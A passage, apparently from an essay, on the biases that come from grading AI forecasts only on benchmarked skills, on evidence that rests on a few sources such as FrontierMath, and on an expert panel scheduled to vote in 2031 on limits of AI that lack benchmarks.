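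Grading forecasts only on skills that have benchmarks can distort the record. In an invented example, forecasters expect AI to take two years to master each of ten skills. Each of the six skills with benchmarks takes one year, and each of the other four takes five. Someone who grades only the benchmarks would conclude that progress was twice as fast as predicted. But the average over all ten skills is 2.6 years, so the forecasters were too optimistic overall.

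The Ledger has the opposite bias, because the predictions that get the most attention tend to be very broad. Todd and the Ledger can therefore reach opposite conclusions about forecasters without either making a mistake.

The record also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, found that repeated observations depend heavily on a few sources and that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the same scale. FrontierMath has both problems. The panel, the AI Digest survey and Todd's grading all rely on it, and correcting it changed the scores by more than the error in many of the forecasts.

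Murphy and colleagues asked a panel about weaknesses that have no benchmark. The panel listed seven limits of current AI, including shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, and poor performance on tasks a model hasn't trained for. Each member then predicted what share of the experts would still call each limit serious at the end of 2030. The experts are due to vote in January 2031. The vote will measure opinion, but it will cover the kind of weakness that the extrapolation argument is about.
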